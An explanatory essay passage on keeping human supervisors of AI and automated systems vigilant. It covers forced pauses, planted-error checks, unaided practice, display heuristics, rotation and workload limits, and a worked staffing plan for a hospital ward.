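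Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible for flying safely, so the experimenters' demand added little. The link between feeling accountable and checking more could also arise because conscientious pilots tend to do both. Either way, an employer probably can't make pilots feel accountable just by telling them they are.

Accountability can also increase over-reliance. A nurse who expects to explain a death may defer to the software more because she finds "I followed the score" easier to defend than "I thought he looked grey". A hospital would do better to hold her accountable for having looked at the patient than for how often she agrees with the score. It would also have to give her time to look, or it would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

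### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can make people think before accepting its advice, for example by hiding the advice until they have recorded their own view. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

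*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forced pauses on people making decisions with an AI. The pauses reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. An organisation that chooses by staff preference may therefore reject the version that reduces over-reliance most.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study in which three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The pauses were particularly ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. Most of the evidence for forced pauses also comes from single decisions, and people who think about a question the first ten times they see it may click through it automatically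 by the thousandth.

Asking people to decide first can also cause under-reliance, since they get attached to their own answers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how good the AI is. The next table uses invented rates for a task with two possible answers.

| | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that the person follows | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong advice that the person overrides | 20% | 50% |
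| Team's accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 78.5% | 82.3% |
| Team's accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 90.2% | 88.7% |

The pause helps with the weaker AI and hurts with the stronger one, and it breaks even when the AI is right about 86% of the time. With the stronger AI, the pause leads the person to correct 30 more errors per 1,000 cases but also to change 45 more correct answers to wrong ones. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as the errors it causes.

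### Training on known errors

Explaining omission and commission errors in advance to the students in Skitka's study helped more than ordering them to verify, but the students who got the explanation still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions.

Trainees may learn more from seeing real mistakes. *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes an exercise at the University of Missouri in which medical students work out which parts of an AI's answer are accurate and which are made up. This is good practice at recognising errors but less useful for vigilance, because the students know there may be errors to find.

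Planted errors test vigilance more directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding known mistakes to an agent's output and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They also warn that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

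One person's results are also very imprecise. If a nurse catches five of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If 30 nurses each see ten planted errors and together catch half, the ward's rate is known to within about six percentage points, provided the results are independent. Reporting only the ward's rate would therefore protect the nurses' privacy and lose little useful information.

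Planted errors can also distort a supervisor's judgement. Suppose a system makes one real error in every 1,000 outputs and the employer plants one in every 50. Planted errors then outnumber real ones by 20 to 1, so the supervisor will mainly learn to recognise planted errors and may start to reject good advice. On a ward, a false low score could also hide a real emergency, so hospitals should plant errors in recorded cases rather than in live care.

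### Practising without the system

Anyone expected to take over from a machine needs to have practised without it. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions were suitable. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that medicine could learn from airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months. He would like AI tools to sometimes test or coach their users instead of only giving answers.

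In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers that Lenharo reports, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Hospitals and medical schools have begun to act. AAMC describes a lecturer who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and guidance that tells students to think for themselves first and check AI second. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a health system, examines every AI tool before trainees use it.

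None of these hospital measures is backed by a trial showing that it preserves skill. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists maintaining skills among the proven benefits of adaptive automation and cites several studies as a group, but one of them, the 1996 flight simulation, measured how well people noticed failures over an hour and a half. A proper trial would randomly assign some staff to regular unaided practice and test everyone without the system a year or more later.

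It is still reasonable to expect practice to help if people practise the skills they are likely to lose. The airline pilots in the NASA experiment had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but had trouble keeping track of the route without the flight computer. If an airline encourages its pilots to steer by hand while the computer navigates, they will mostly practise the skill that was holding up. A hospital ward would make the same mistake if it had nurses copy readings onto paper and add up the score but never asked them which patient worried them most.

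Practice takes time, so employers have to choose which skills to keep. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth in Ohio, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need that skill, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Wachter likewise says it is "fine" that he can no longer read a map.

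Some old skills aren't worth saving, but a skill can look obsolete while people still need it when the system is unavailable or when they have to judge whether it is wrong. Wachter can usually tell when his phone has misdirected him because he ends up in the wrong place. A nurse who can't assess a patient unaided may not discover the system's error until the patient collapses. The problem in Chehade's example also took 15 or 20 years to resolve, and some patients presumably needed a surgeon with the old skill in the meantime.

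### Displays and joint-activity heuristics

Designers can make a system's mistakes easier to notice. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for this. The ward examples in the table are invented.

| Heuristic | What it could mean on the ward |
|---|---|
| Signals stand out and differ from each other | The alarm for failing breathing sounds unlike the one for a loose sensor |
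| Data form patterns that people can recognise | Pulse, breathing and temperature share a time scale, so a joint rise is obvious |
| The display matches the world's complexity and uncertainty | A graph of the night's readings accompanies the single number |
| Data appear in context | The man's pulse appears beside his usual pulse |
| Technology is no more assertive than necessary | A mild fever changes a colour and makes no sound |
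| The system defers to people | The nurse can overrule the score |
| People can do more or less of the work themselves | She has time to assess a patient by hand if she wants to |
| The big picture and the details appear together | One screen has all eight patients and their main readings |
| People can move easily between views | She can open one patient's record without losing sight of the rest |
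| The display explains how the system works in general | It lists the readings that go into the score |
| The display explains the current output | It says that the score is low mainly because the pulse is slow |
| Modes and changes of mode are clear | A banner says that someone has paused the alarms |
| The system's behaviour is predictable | The screen says which readings would trigger a call |
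| People can see when the system doesn't fit the world | The drug chart sits beside the score, so she can spot the beta blocker |

The last heuristic is the hardest to follow, because the display has to help people notice problems that the system can't detect. Designers can't program a warning for every such problem, but they can show the raw evidence so that a person may notice when something doesn't fit.

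Jalaeian and colleagues drew the list from 120 articles. They revised it after eight practitioners used an early version on five designs, and again after 13 more each used it to assess two technologies. This process can make a list clear and practical, but it doesn't test whether a system that follows the list causes less over-reliance. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need evaluation in practice. Joint Activity Testing would be one way to evaluate them.

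Experiments suggest that showing the evidence beside the advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Skitka's students had both on one screen and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Designers should therefore consider how long a check takes. A nurse can glance at a graph of six hours of pulse readings if it is already on the screen, but she will seldom open three menus to find it.

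The heuristics also conflict with forced pauses. Jalaeian and colleagues rank a technology's assertiveness from doing nothing, through highlighting and recommending, up to taking control. Second from the top is a "hard stop", which halts the user's work until some condition is met. A pause that hides the score until the nurse has entered her own view is a hard stop. Their main worry is an assertive system that misleads people. A blank box for her opinion avoids that danger because it doesn't push her towards a wrong answer, but it still takes time she may need for a patient.

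### Rotation, limits and workload

All of these measures need people with time to carry them out. Sri Adusumalli, an executive at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, told a panel that hospitals can't rely on people to watch over algorithms because people are "terrible at vigilance", and added, "Plus, there are not enough humans" (Becker's Health IT, 2026). Spending on AI can also leave less money for staff. Scientific American reports that members of the New York State Nurses Association complained to a city council committee about private hospital systems spending heavily on AI projects while their units remain understaffed.

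Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts. Rotation should help attention, since Bainbridge puts the limit for watching a quiet display at half an hour. But it can damage situation awareness, because each new supervisor has to learn what is going on. If supervisors change every 30 minutes and need 15 to build a picture of the plant, nobody on duty has a full picture half the time. The outgoing supervisor could stay for those 15 minutes, but the plant would need 50% more supervisors. Longer turns with short breaks may be a better compromise where the situation is complicated.

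To limit how many systems one person supervises, managers can start by calculating how much time the checks take. If a coding agent needs a four-minute check every 24 minutes, a programmer can supervise at most six agents, and only if she does nothing else and none of them goes wrong. With four agents, she has eight spare minutes in every 24 to deal with problems. Managers will be tempted to set the limit at six, because six agents finish more work than four when nothing goes wrong. The limit should also be lower if the agents tend to fail together, for example because they all depend on the same database.

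An employer could instead adjust the flow of work to how busy the supervisor is. Many security teams already send only the riskiest computer alerts to a person, but they treat that person's capacity to review alerts as constant. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose accounting for workload on submarines, where a sailor who tracks nearby vessels would also monitor cyber alerts from nearly a thousand pieces of equipment.

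The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records, without sensors on the sailor's body. For example, more than 15 tracked vessels or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load. The software would then handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the most important steps in its reasoning about the rest. When communications were open, it could send a difficult case to experts on shore.

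This hypothesis is untested. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such data predict how well a person reviews alerts, and that their thresholds need calibrating. A busy moment may also be when a real attack would do the most damage. They answer that the system would estimate exposure to attack separately and show more alerts when exposure was high. That deals with the problem when only workload or exposure is high, but when both are, the sailor still has more alerts to review and less time to review them.

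The system could also cause complacency, because a sailor who sees fewer alerts may assume the software has handled the rest correctly. Conklin and colleagues would therefore log every alert the software handled alone and require the sailor to review a sample regularly. These precautions seem sensible for any system that filters what its supervisor sees.

### A plan for one ward

Suppose a ward has 24 patients and three nurses on a ten-hour night shift. Each nurse has eight patients and visits each of them three times. Two neighbouring wards have the same arrangement. The times in the plan below are invented but plausible.

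| Measure | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look first | The nurse marks each patient "worried" or "not worried" before the score appears | 24 marks of 20 seconds, or 8 minutes a night |
| Score by hand | Once a round, she assesses one patient fully before seeing the score | 3 assessments of 3 minutes, or 9 minutes a night |
| Show the evidence | The screen puts the night's readings, their age and the drug chart beside the score | Changes to the software |
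| Practise without it | She works through recorded cases, some with wrong scores, and a simulated computer crash | 3 hours every six months |
| Share a nurse | One extra nurse goes to whichever of the three wards needs help | 10 nurses in place of 9 |
| Hold back minor reminders | While a nurse deals with an emergency, hers go to the extra nurse | Less time for the extra nurse's other work |

The first two measures take 17 minutes a night, about 3% of each nurse's shift. The nurse learns the right answer after each recorded case, because explanations seem to help mainly when people also get feedback.

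Looking first takes time, which is dangerous in an emergency. Any score above the emergency threshold therefore appears at once, so nobody has to fill in a box before an alarm sounds for a patient who has stopped breathing. The pause applies only to lower scores, which are also the ones that could falsely reassure the nurse. Because nothing prompts her to think before calling a doctor about a high score, there are more false alarms. The ward accepts them because a delay could kill a patient, and an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes of the doctor's time.

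However, that exception weakens the practice. If high scores always sound an alarm, the nurse can infer from silence that the score isn't high, so she is never judging the patient entirely on her own. Switching off the alarm to give her better practice would be reckless. She can work without it only in the recorded cases, so the plan needs both those and the assessments on the ward.

Nurses have to skip scoring by hand when a patient needs urgent help. But on an understaffed ward this will happen almost every night, so the nurses there will get the least practice. The ward should count the skipped assessments and treat a high number as a sign that it needs more staff, not that the nurses are at fault.

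Sharing one extra nurse among three wards is a cheap way to provide slack. If each ward needs help in one hour out of ten, and their emergencies are unrelated, two or more will need help at once in only about 3% of hours. But a software crash would hit all three wards together, and the extra nurse would have 72 patients to help with. The hospital therefore also needs paper charts and a list of staff it can call in.

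The hospital can also estimate what the plan must achieve to justify the nursing time. Suppose that one patient a week on each ward gets seriously worse despite a low score, and that nurses now miss half of these patients. If looking first and scoring by hand reduced the share missed to 40%, each ward would catch about five more patients a year. The two measures take about 310 hours of nursing a year on each ward, or about 60 hours for each extra patient caught. Many hospitals would think that a good use of time, but if the pauses failed as they did in the psychiatric study, those hours would bring no benefit.

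One ward could not find out which had happened. Reliably distinguishing a 40% miss rate from a 50% one takes about 390 such patients under each arrangement, and a single ward would need more than seven years to see that many. Thirty wards would see them in about three months per arrangement, so hospitals would have to run the trial together.
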